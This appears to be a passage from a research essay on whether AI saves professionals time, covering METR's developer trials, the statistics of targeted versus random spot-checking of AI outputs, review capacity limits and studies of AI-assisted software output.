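When effects vary this much, an average over many experiments is a poor guide to any one job. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that the largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI mostly covers systems that predate today's leading language models, many of them simple classifiers. They also report that the results vary widely, and that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

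### Developers who expected to save time

The clearest evidence that professionals misjudge where AI will help comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

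The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each one, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided, usually by a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

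Before starting, developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). After the study, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. On average, 34 economists forecast a reduction of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast one of 38%.

The slowdown also suggests overuse. Developers could choose not to use AI, so anyone who knew where it would slow them down could have avoided most of the loss. But in the analysed screen recordings, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. Some of this may have been deliberate, since several developers found work with AI less tiring and may have accepted a slower pace. Others said the study had led them to use AI more than was productive. Neither explains why developers believed afterwards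 that AI had saved them time.

Individual developers' failure to notice the slowdown is not surprising, because each completed only about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total. The margin of error for one developer is therefore about four times as wide as for the whole trial (on a logarithmic scale). A developer on whom AI had no effect could have measured anything from a 46% saving to an 86% slowdown. But chance should make some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so it does not explain why they were too optimistic on average.

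The developers noticed many of the AI's errors. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and all of them said they had to modify AI-generated code. Their projects also had strict review standards, so the finished work rarely contained mistakes. Poor output therefore mainly slowed them down, whereas many of the consultants who used GPT-4 submitted a wrong answer.

### METR's later estimates

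The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to experienced developers working on code they knew well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom were in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

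METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but it considers these figures very weak evidence of how much, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

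Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his.

A small number of missing tasks could change the result considerably. Suppose developers hold back a fifth of their tasks, and AI halves the time these take but saves only 4% on the rest. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 13%, but the trial would measure 4%. It would also measure 4% if the developers were wrong and AI saved only 4% on the tasks they held back, because it has no data on the tasks about which developers had the strongest expectations.

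The forecast of a 24% saving was wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it may have been close to right a year later. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 reported much larger gains. Their median estimate was that AI tools made them three times as fast, which would cut task time by two-thirds (METR, 2026). Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, but they would also be consistent if respondents made the same misjudgement in every answer.

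METR sees reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its staff gave lower figures for the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects. The survey cannot show how large that gap is now because it did not measure respondents' actual speed, and the second trial excluded many of the keenest users.

### Average forecasts and individual tasks

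The first METR trial shows that professionals can be badly wrong about the average effect of AI, but they may still be able to tell which tasks it will help with. A professional could be far too optimistic about AI and still rank tasks correctly by how much it helps, or could estimate the average exactly and get the ranking backwards.

| Task | Actual change with AI | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
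|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40% | −80% | +60% |
| B | −10% | −50% | +30% |
| C | +30% | −10% | −10% |
| D | +60% | +20% | −40% |
| Average | +10% | −30% | +10% |

Ana and Ben each use AI wherever they expect it to save time. Ana uses it on tasks A, B and C and finishes all four tasks in 380 minutes, 20 fewer than without AI. Ben uses it on C and D and takes 490 minutes. In a trial that collected only forecasts of the average, Ben would appear to be the better forecaster, but Ana is much better at deciding what to delegate.

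Becker and colleagues collected forecasts of how long individual tasks would take. These had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But a developer can get such a correlation just by knowing which tasks are bigger. To test whether she knows where AI helps, researchers would have to compare the time she expects AI to save on each task with the time it actually saves. They can't observe the actual saving for a single task in this trial, because each was done only once, either with AI or without it.

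Researchers could instead split the tasks into upper and lower halves by predicted time saving and measure AI's effect in each. With 246 tasks, however, they could detect only a very large difference. If AI left task times unchanged in one half, it would have to increase them by about 36% in the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

Developers seem to have known something about where AI helps. Before the coin flip, they rated how familiar they were with each type of task, though the researchers collected these ratings only in the second half of the study. AI slowed developers down more on familiar tasks. Developers can recognise such tasks in advance, so they could use this pattern to decide when to work without AI. Several developers described the same pattern. One was working for the first time with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer records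 changes to code, and said the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that AI could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate and warn that their trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

The saving on a particular task is easier to measure if many people do the same task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used fixed tasks. Its 600 online participants read a description of a task and predicted how much time and effort it would take them alone and with help, either from AI or from another person described as highly intelligent. A separate sample did the tasks, so the researchers could compare predicted with actual times. The paper concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. But the participants were not professionals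 predicting the results of their own work, so the study cannot show how well an experienced developer or consultant would predict the benefits.

A direct test of the third premise, that people misjudge where AI errs, would combine features of these experiments. Professionals would see a set of realistic tasks and predict which ones AI would get wrong. Some would then do each task with AI and others without it, and experts would grade the results. The tasks would have to fairly represent the professionals' normal work, since a set chosen to mislead AI, like the brand task, would exaggerate the risk. Fixed tasks, which METR lists among the designs it may use next, would also stop developers from holding back the tasks they least want to do without AI.

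## Spot-checking hard-looking outputs compared with checking at random

A professional who can't say which tasks an AI system will get wrong may still suspect that most of its mistakes are in the difficult work, and check that first. According to the fourth premise, this gives her no advantage over checking outputs at random. Whether that is true depends on how much more often the difficult-looking outputs are wrong, and on what she wants the check to achieve.

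### Finding errors and counting them

People spot-check either to find and correct errors or to estimate how many there are. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters wants to find errors when it checks today's letters before sending them, but it wants an estimate when it decides whether to keep the system. Targeted review is suited to finding errors, and uniform review to estimating their number.

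Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 500. Assume for now that she notices every error in the outputs she checks. If she picks the 500 at random, she finds 10 errors on average. If she picks the 500 that look hardest, the number she finds depends on the error rate in that group.

| Error rate among the 500 hardest-looking outputs | Errors found there | Errors found by 500 random checks | Gain | Errors left after targeted review |
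|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30 | 10 | 3 | 170 |
| 2% (difficulty is uninformative) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 190 |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 195 |

The general rule is short. Let *e* be the overall error rate and *e*ₕ the error rate in the hard-looking group. Then *n* checks find *n* × *e*ₕ errors in the group and *n* × *e* errors at random, so

gain = *e*ₕ / *e*.

Targeted review therefore finds more errors than random checking whenever the hard-looking outputs have a higher error rate than average. It finds fewer only if the system fails more often on easy-looking tasks than on hard-looking ones, as in the last row.

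The gain cannot exceed 1/*e*, which is 50 here, because no group of outputs can have an error rate above 100%. The reviewer also cannot find more errors than exist, so she can find at most 200 instead of 10, which limits the gain to 20.

Even a threefold gain leaves most of the errors in place. The share of all errors she finds is the gain multiplied by the share of outputs she checks, here 3 × 5%, or 15%. After corrections, the error rate is 1.7% with targeted review and 1.9% with uniform review. She could check more, but the gain usually shrinks as she moves on to outputs that look easier, and it reaches 1 when she checks everything.

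### Gains on real AI outputs

Most studies that compare rules for choosing which outputs to check use the model's own confidence, not difficulty for humans. Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, had four models classify tweets about 16 disasters, for example by whether they were useful for humanitarian aid. Checking the 20% of classifications with the lowest stated confidence did better than checking a random 20% in 63 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster.

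The advantage of checking low-confidence outputs over checking at random varied a great deal. For Canadian wildfires, checking GPT-4o's least confident fifth raised accuracy from 92% to 99%. Checking a random fifth would have removed only about 1.6 points of error, so targeting removed a little over four times as much. For a California earthquake, targeting raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 74% to 80%, only about 1.2 times the improvement expected from random checking. The exception was Mistral 7B on a cyclone in Vanuatu, where targeting did worse than random checking, removing 2 points of error instead of 3.6. The published accuracies are rounded, so these ratios are rough. The study simulated the reviewer and assumed she corrects every mistake, which its authors acknowledge is probably too optimistic.

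Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested a smaller checking budget of 5% of answers. Three open models solved mathematics problems and then scored their own answers. The lowest-scoring 5% contained between 8% and 31% of the errors, compared with 5% for a random check, or 1.6 to 6.2 times as many.

The lowest of those figures, for Llama 3.1 8B, is better than it looks because the model got 49% of the answers in that set wrong. Even a perfect selection of 5% of the answers could find only about a tenth of the errors, a gain of 2 over random checking. A smaller gain therefore suggests worse targeting only when the systems being compared have similar error rates.

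Nor can she read the gain off an AUROC figure. Gulati and Wunder prove that, if a reviewer could try every budget from nothing to everything, the average share of errors she would find is

*e*/2 + (1 − *e*) × AUROC.

AUROC gives as much weight to how well a score picks out errors when 80% of outputs are checked as when 5% are. For Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school problems, the model's own score had an AUROC of 0.873 and a separately trained predictor's score had 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance. But when only 5% of outputs were checked, choosing them by the predictor's score caught 40% of the errors, while choosing them by the model's own score caught 31%.

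There is less evidence on targeting checks by apparent difficulty. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. The people who wrote the questions rated each one easy, medium or hard and listed up to five criteria for a correct answer. The assistants missed at least one criterion in 16.6% of answers to easy questions and 30.8% of answers to hard ones. They missed 13.0% of the individual criteria on easy questions and 12.6% on hard ones.

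A likely explanation is that answers to hard questions have to cover more. The paper's example of an easy question asks only for the definition of "risk", while its hard example covers several articles of the law and the duties of more than one party. A reviewer who counts faulty answers would find more of them by starting with the hard ones. But if every criterion takes her equally long to check, she would find about as many failed criteria in an hour on easy answers as in an hour on hard ones.

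A regulatory consultancy produced these results in a small test, with an AI model as the main judge. The question writers could also generate trial answers from AI models while drafting, so their ratings may partly reflect where those models did poorly.

### Errors that the reviewer misses

The assumption that a reviewer notices every error is least plausible for difficult work. In the second survey by Zhou and colleagues, participants often accepted wrong answers to questions they could recognise as hard. What matters to the reviewer is how many errors she notices, so the rule becomes

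gain = (*e*ₕ × *d*ₕ) / (*e* × *d*),

where *d*ₕ is her detection rate on the hard-looking group and *d* is the share of all 200 errors that she would notice if she examined everything.

In the favourable case, 6% of the 500 hardest-looking outputs are wrong, so 30 errors are in that group and 170 are elsewhere. Suppose she notices 90% of the errors elsewhere.

| Detection rate on hard-looking outputs | Errors noticed by targeted review | Errors noticed by uniform review | Gain |
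|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 18 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 12 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 27% | 8 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 6 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

Even if hard-looking outputs contain three times as many errors, checking them is no better than checking at random for a reviewer who notices only about a quarter of those errors. Two reviewers could therefore agree on which answers are hard and still have good reason to check different ones. The table also treats the detection rate as fixed, although a tired reviewer will probably notice fewer errors.

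### Why targeted review cannot measure the error rate

Suppose the reviewer checks the 500 hardest-looking outputs, finds 30 errors and concludes that the system is wrong 6% of the time. She would expect 600 errors in the whole batch, three times the true number. If only 1% of the hard-looking outputs were wrong, she would find 5 errors and expect 100 in the batch, half the true number. She can't tell from her results alone whether her estimate is too high or too low.

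*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much a partial check establishes on its own. Applied to the reviewer's 30 errors, the formula gives an overall error rate between 0.3%, if the other 9,500 outputs are all right, and 95.3%, if they are all wrong. More checks of hard-looking outputs would barely narrow this range. If she assumed that the other outputs are wrong no more often than the hard-looking ones, the upper limit would fall to 6%, but premise 4 disputes that assumption.

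A change in which outputs people check can look like a change in the system. If a team checks outputs at random in March and switches to hard-looking ones in April, the number of errors it finds may rise from 10 to 30 even though the system hasn't changed.

Random checks avoid these problems because chance rather than her judgement decides which outputs the reviewer sees. If she finds 10 errors in 500 random checks, her estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%. Manufacturers have long used random checks in *acceptance sampling*, where an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch based on the number of defects in a random sample. If the reviewer accepted any batch with at most 5 errors in 500 random checks, she would accept a batch with a 0.5% error rate about 96% of the time and one with a 2% error rate about 6% of the time. These percentages would not be valid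 if she chose the 500 outputs herself.

Random selection doesn't make up for missed errors. A reviewer who notices 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks will estimate an error rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 2%. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) reports a similar limit in tests of how to assign requests to different models. Random re-evaluation removed the bias from selectively collected records, but a distorted evaluator's errors remained.

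### Designs that do both

A reviewer can check hard-looking outputs more often than others and still estimate the overall error rate if she selects at random within each group and knows each output's chance of being checked.

The simplest such design is *stratified sampling*. She divides the outputs into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the stratum:

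estimated error rate = Σ *W*ⱼ × *ê*ⱼ,

where *W*ⱼ is stratum *j*'s share of all outputs and *ê*ⱼ is the error rate in the sample from it. Suppose she checks 250 of the 500 hard-looking outputs and 250 of the other 9,500, and finds 15 errors in the first sample (6%) and 4 in the second (1.6%). Her estimate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1.6% = 1.82%, or 182 errors, which is close to the true 200. If she had ignored the weights, her 19 errors in 500 checks would have suggested 380.

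The variance of the estimate is

Σ *W*ⱼ² × (1 − *n*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ) × *S*ⱼ² / *n*ⱼ,

where *N*ⱼ is the number of outputs in the stratum, *n*ⱼ is the number checked and *S*ⱼ² is approximately *e*ⱼ(1 − *e*ⱼ). *Neyman allocation* chooses the *n*ⱼ that make this variance as small as possible for a fixed number of checks. It makes them proportional to *N*ⱼ × *S*ⱼ, so a stratum gets more checks if it is large or if its outputs are a less predictable mix of right and wrong.

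The table applies these formulas to the batch in which 6% of the hard-looking outputs are wrong. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 2%.

| How the 500 checks are divided | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10 | 0.61 points |
| Neyman allocation: 43 hard-looking, 457 others | 11 | 0.60 points |
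| 250 hard-looking, 250 others | 19 | 0.79 points |
| 400 hard-looking, 100 others | 26 | 1.25 points |
| All hard-looking | 30 | No valid estimate |

Neyman allocation finds only slightly more errors than random checks, and its estimate is only slightly better. In this batch, checking the outputs that look hard finds three times as many errors as checking at random. But knowing which outputs look hard barely improves the estimate of the total number of errors, because 170 of the 200 errors are in the large group that looks easy. Splitting the checks evenly finds about a third fewer errors than targeted review, but gives an estimate not much worse than the best available.

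Choi and colleagues tested such designs on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it got 80.5% right. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits for each design. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.46 points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation. Ungrouped random checks would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence reduced the number of checks needed by roughly a fifth. When every group got the same number of checks, the typical error rose to 4.56 points, because too many checks went to small groups with unusual confidence levels. Models' stated confidence was often badly calibrated, but the grouping only has to separate better answers from worse ones, and the estimates were still right on average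 in all three designs.

A reviewer with a score for every output can go further and give each its own chance of a check. To estimate the error rate, she then uses *Horvitz–Thompson weights*, which count every error she finds as 1/*π* errors, where *π* is the chance that she would check that output:

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*π*ᵢ, summed over the errors found.

In the even split above, a hard-looking output had a 1 in 2 chance of being checked and any other output had a 1 in 38 chance. The 15 errors found in hard-looking outputs and the 4 found in the others therefore give an estimate of 15 × 2 + 4 × 38 = 182 errors, the same as before. The method fails if any output has no chance of being checked, and its estimates become erratic if some outputs have a very small chance. A single error in an output with a 1 in 500 chance would count as 500 errors, more than the batch contains.

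Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine unequal chances with a model's predictions. Their method checks mostly the cases where the model is uncertain and relies on its predictions elsewhere, yet still produces valid confidence intervals. Applied to an error rate, the estimate starts with the predicted probability of error, *p̂*, for every output and uses the checked ones to correct it:

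estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × [Σ *p̂*ᵢ over all outputs + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ)/*π*ᵢ over checked outputs],

where *y* is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the estimate is precise. If they are bad, the estimate is still right on average but can vary a lot. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce overly noisy estimates and wide intervals, and treats uniform sampling as the naive alternative that good scores should beat. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning from the data how strongly the choice of cases should follow the scores. This matters for premise 4 because a reviewer who doesn't know where errors fall has, in effect, a poor uncertainty score.

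For many teams, it is enough to target most checks and keep a fixed share, a *random reserve*, for outputs drawn at random from the rest. Lawyers do something similar when they have to hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. They often use software to rank a large collection, read only the documents near the top, and then estimate how many relevant ones they missed by drawing a random sample from the discarded documents, called an elusion test. A reserve needs to be fairly large to be informative. If a team finds no errors in 100 random checks, the 3/*n* bound shows only that fewer than about 3% of the remaining outputs are wrong.

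### Checking where errors would matter most

So far, every error has counted the same. In practice, a wrong dose in a prescription matters more than a wrong adjective in a newsletter. People can usually tell which outputs would do more harm if they were wrong, even if they have no idea which ones are wrong.

Suppose an error costs $1,000 in 500 of 10,000 outputs and $20 in the rest, and 2% of the outputs in each group are wrong. Checking the 500 high-stakes outputs finds 10 errors on average, the same as checking 500 at random, but it prevents $10,000 of losses instead of $690. If only 1% of the high-stakes outputs were wrong, checking them would still prevent $5,000 of losses, compared with $440 for random checks.

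Checking the outputs where an error would do the most harm therefore still works when nobody can predict where the errors are. It fails only if people misjudge the stakes, or if errors in high-stakes outputs are so rare or so hard to notice that checking those outputs prevents no more harm than checking at random. A programmer might misjudge the stakes of a short helper function, for example, and skip it without realizing that hundreds of other programs use it.

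Financial auditors have a standard method of this kind, called *monetary-unit sampling*. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value, so an auditor is ten times as likely to check a $10,000 invoice as a $1,000 one. Because she knows each item's chance of selection, she can also estimate the total misstatement in the accounts.

Stakes and difficulty are only two of the things that make a check worthwhile. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

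(risk of error × ease of repair × impact) / cost of review.

They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had made wrong on purpose, with room to review only 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the full formula. But a reviewer could have repaired about 102 of the selected answers from the available evidence with the full formula, compared with about 43 with the risk-only ranking.

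However, the full formula left more severe errors unreviewed because it prioritised mistakes that are easy to fix, such as a wrong number when the correct one is in the source table. The main measure also does not count the benefit of withholding an answer that nobody can repair, although a hospital would often gain more by stopping a dangerous letter than by correcting a date. The researchers assumed the values for ease of repair and impact, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of formula matters than it does for which formula to use.

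### When premise 4 holds

For finding errors, what counts is how many a reviewer notices per hour. If a hard-looking output takes *c*ₕ minutes to check and an average one takes *c*, targeted review has no advantage exactly when

(*e*ₕ/*e*) × (*d*ₕ/*d*) × (*c*/*c*ₕ) ≤ 1.

If she wants to prevent harm, she has to multiply the left side by the average harm of the errors she would notice in the group, divided by the average harm of the errors she would notice across all outputs. If she wants only to estimate the error rate, targeted review has no advantage over random checking, even if she can predict where errors occur.

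People can often misjudge where errors fall and still guess slightly better than chance, which is enough for the first ratio to exceed 1. Their frequent misjudgments therefore don't by themselves establish premise 4.

In three studies, AI models made errors more often on the items that people often fail than on the whole set, so checking those items would have found more errors than checking the same number at random. In the Korean exam study by Park and colleagues, models with extended reasoning got 41% of the hard questions wrong, about 1.5 times their error rate of about 27% on all questions. On van Noord and Voors's Dutch puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was 2.5 times as high on the puzzles that no participant solved as on the whole set. In Arthur's study of short stories, the hard items made up a third of the set but contained 16 of the 22 errors that GPT-OSS-20B made at high effort,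 which is 2.2 times the overall error rate. Users who have to judge difficulty themselves will probably gain less over random checking.

These gains are small enough that the other two ratios can cancel them. A gain of 1.5 disappears if the reviewer is only two-thirds as likely to notice an error in a hard answer, or if hard answers take her 1.5 times as long to check. Either is plausible in law or mathematics. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim, but it may well be true of a reviewer who is worst at checking hard answers.

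She can test the first two ratios together by splitting her checks evenly between hard-looking outputs and a random sample of the rest. She might notice 15 errors in one group and 4 in the other. If both groups were equally likely to yield an error, a difference that large would arise only about 2% of the time. A gain of 1.5 is much harder to confirm, because she would expect only 7 or 8 errors in the hard-looking group and 5 in the other. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that gain from luck, she would need about 3,400 checks in each group, or about 14 batches of this size.

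## What checking costs when every output must be checked

A reviewer who can't tell which outputs are likely to be wrong can still lower the error rate by checking more of them. According to the fifth premise, she ends up checking nearly everything, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. How much depends mainly on how long a check takes compared with doing the work herself.

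### How many outputs she has to check

Suppose a system gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer checks a share *q* of the outputs at random and has a detection rate of *d*. She corrects a share *qd* of the errors, which leaves a *residual error rate* of

*p*(1 − *qd*).

This assumes that her corrections are right and that she never rejects a right output. To bring the residual error rate down to a tolerance *t*, she has to check

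*q* = (1 − *t*/*p*) / *d*.

If an AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer notices 90% of the errors in the outputs she checks, she has to check 89% of all outputs to get the error rate down to the 1% she can tolerate. Checking every output would leave an error rate of 0.5%. If she noticed only 70% of errors, checking every output would still leave 1.5% of them wrong, which is above her limit.

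The share of outputs she has to check depends on how far the error rate exceeds her tolerance. With the same tolerance and detection rate, she would have to check 56% of outputs if the system erred 2% of the time, and none if it erred 1% of the time. She has to check nearly every output only when the system errs several times as often as she can accept. A more accurate system needs less checking even if its errors are just as hard to foresee.

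Knowing where errors fall also reduces the number of checks. Suppose 90% of the errors lie in a fifth of the outputs, and she can recognise which outputs those are. If she checks only that fifth, she corrects 81% of all errors, which leaves an error rate of 0.95%, just within her tolerance.

### From outputs to minutes

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 5 minutes to get an output and 30 to check one, and the reviewer spends 60 minutes redoing each output she finds to be wrong. If she checks 89% of the outputs at random, the average time per task is

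5 + 0.89 × 30 + 0.04 × 60 ≈ 34 minutes,

where 0.04 is the share of outputs that she checks, finds wrong and redoes. If she can recognise the risky fifth and checks only that, the average is about 13 minutes. Both are much faster than working by hand, but not knowing where the errors are costs her 21 minutes per task.

That cost depends on how long each check takes:

| Minutes per check | Average time, checking the risky fifth | Average time, checking 89% at random | Average time, checking everything |
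|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.7 |
| 30 | 13.4 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| 50 | 17.4 | 51.8 | 57.7 |
| 60 | 19.4 | 60.7 | 67.7 |

It hardly matters that errors are unpredictable when a check takes one minute, because knowing where they fall would save less than a minute per task. But if a check takes as long as the task itself, a reviewer who can't predict where the errors fall would be better off without AI, while one who can would still save two-thirds of her time.

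Let *H* be the time the task takes by hand and *A* the time it takes to get an output from the AI. If she checks everything, the gain disappears when a check takes

*H*(1 − *pd*) − *A* = 60 × 0.955 − 5 ≈ 52 minutes.

Checking every output always reduces the gain from delegating, but in this example it eliminates the gain only if each check takes at least about 87% as long as doing the work. If only 89% of the outputs need checking, the gain disappears when each check takes 59 minutes.

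Both figures are high because errors are rare. If the system got 40% of its outputs wrong, redoing the tasks where she noticed an error would take almost 22 minutes per task on average, and the break-even point for checking everything would fall to about 33 minutes. If she could repair each error in 5 minutes instead of starting again, the break-even point would rise to 53 minutes. People sometimes use AI when working without it would be faster, as experienced developers did in METR's first trial.

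The comparison also assumes that her own work meets the 1% tolerance. If she gets 2% of tasks wrong by hand, checking and correcting the AI's outputs would be both faster and more accurate, since it would leave errors in about 1.1% of them.

If someone still has to check a draft, the time saved in writing it is a poor measure of the total time saved. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool called AutoIND cut the time needed to draft applications for drug trials by about 97%, but experts still had to correct the terminology and check that the drafts were complete. Suppose a draft used to take 100 hours to write and 40 to review. If the AI writes it in 3 hours and the review still takes 40, the total falls by 69%. If the review takes 80 hours because the reviewers no longer know how the writer reached each statement, the total falls by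 only 41%.

### When reviewers run out of time

An organisation may not have enough reviewers for all the checks it needs, even if each check is worth the time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time needed to review one properly and *C* the reviewers' total time. Reviewers with 150 hours a week can check 300 outputs at 30 minutes each. If a system gets 5% of those outputs wrong and the reviewers notice 90% of the errors, they miss 1.5 errors a week on average. If the number of outputs doubles and they check only half, they miss 1.5 errors among those they check and leave another 15 in the rest. Twice the output therefore leaves 11 times as many errors.

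They could instead spend 15 minutes on each output, but they would probably notice fewer errors. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with less time per application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers may help only for a while. Naito calculates that doubling review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito describes the whole constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The constraint also applies only to work that nobody can check mechanically.

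### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before they merge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

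| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, if the shares and totals cover the same months. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

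People at the company at first reviewed 89% of its pull requests, which happens to be the share that the reviewer in the earlier example had to check. With that example's error and detection rates, a drop to 68% would raise the residual error rate from 1% to 1.9%, unless the AI tools caught the errors in the pull requests that people no longer reviewed.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The code may have been good, or the AI reviewers may have caught most of the errors. But these measures are coarse, and He and colleagues point out that they miss many defects and maintenance problems.

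Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. That period includes waiting time, so the difference does not show that reviewers worked 20% longer on each one.

The study covers one company, which gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. After controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, less than the doubling in the raw data. The review figures are simple before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot show how much of the change AI caused.

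Contrary to the fifth premise, this company kept most of the gain and let the share of work checked by people fall. The target it had chosen counted merged pull requests, so it measured the gain but not the loss of human review.

### More code than finished software

Across many projects, AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The estimated effects of adopting all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, were:

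| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output is useless until someone reviews it. At each stage where AI does the work, the usable amount is

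min(*a*, *φh*),

where *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the time a person spends reviewing and *φ* is the amount she can review per hour. Once the AI produces more than *φh*, any further output is wasted.

Each stage also combines the previous stage's output with new effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra output from earlier stages is a poor substitute for this effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that elasticity, if a 1% increase in code would raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only 26% with no extra human effort.

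The data fit this explanation, but Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from the shrinking gains. People also have to decide what to build and when to publish it, and they may put more changes into each release. Some of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be. The gap between code and releases is therefore only an upper limit on what a shortage of checking could explain.

### What makes an answer cheap to check

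Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To find the prime factors of 8,051 by hand, a person might try dividing it by every prime number up to 83. If an AI system answers 83 and 97, she needs only one multiplication to check that their product is right. She can also check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation.

Such a check may cover only part of the answer. If a system gives 3 as the only solution of *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0, substitution confirms that 3 is a solution but does not reveal that 1 and 2 are too. It is generally easier to check what a system has found than to check that it has missed nothing.

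Programmers can check code by running tests, which take time to write but almost no time to repeat. Ten hours of writing tests adds only 0.6 minutes per output if the tests apply to 1,000 outputs. But someone who needs new tests for every program has to spend time writing them for each one.

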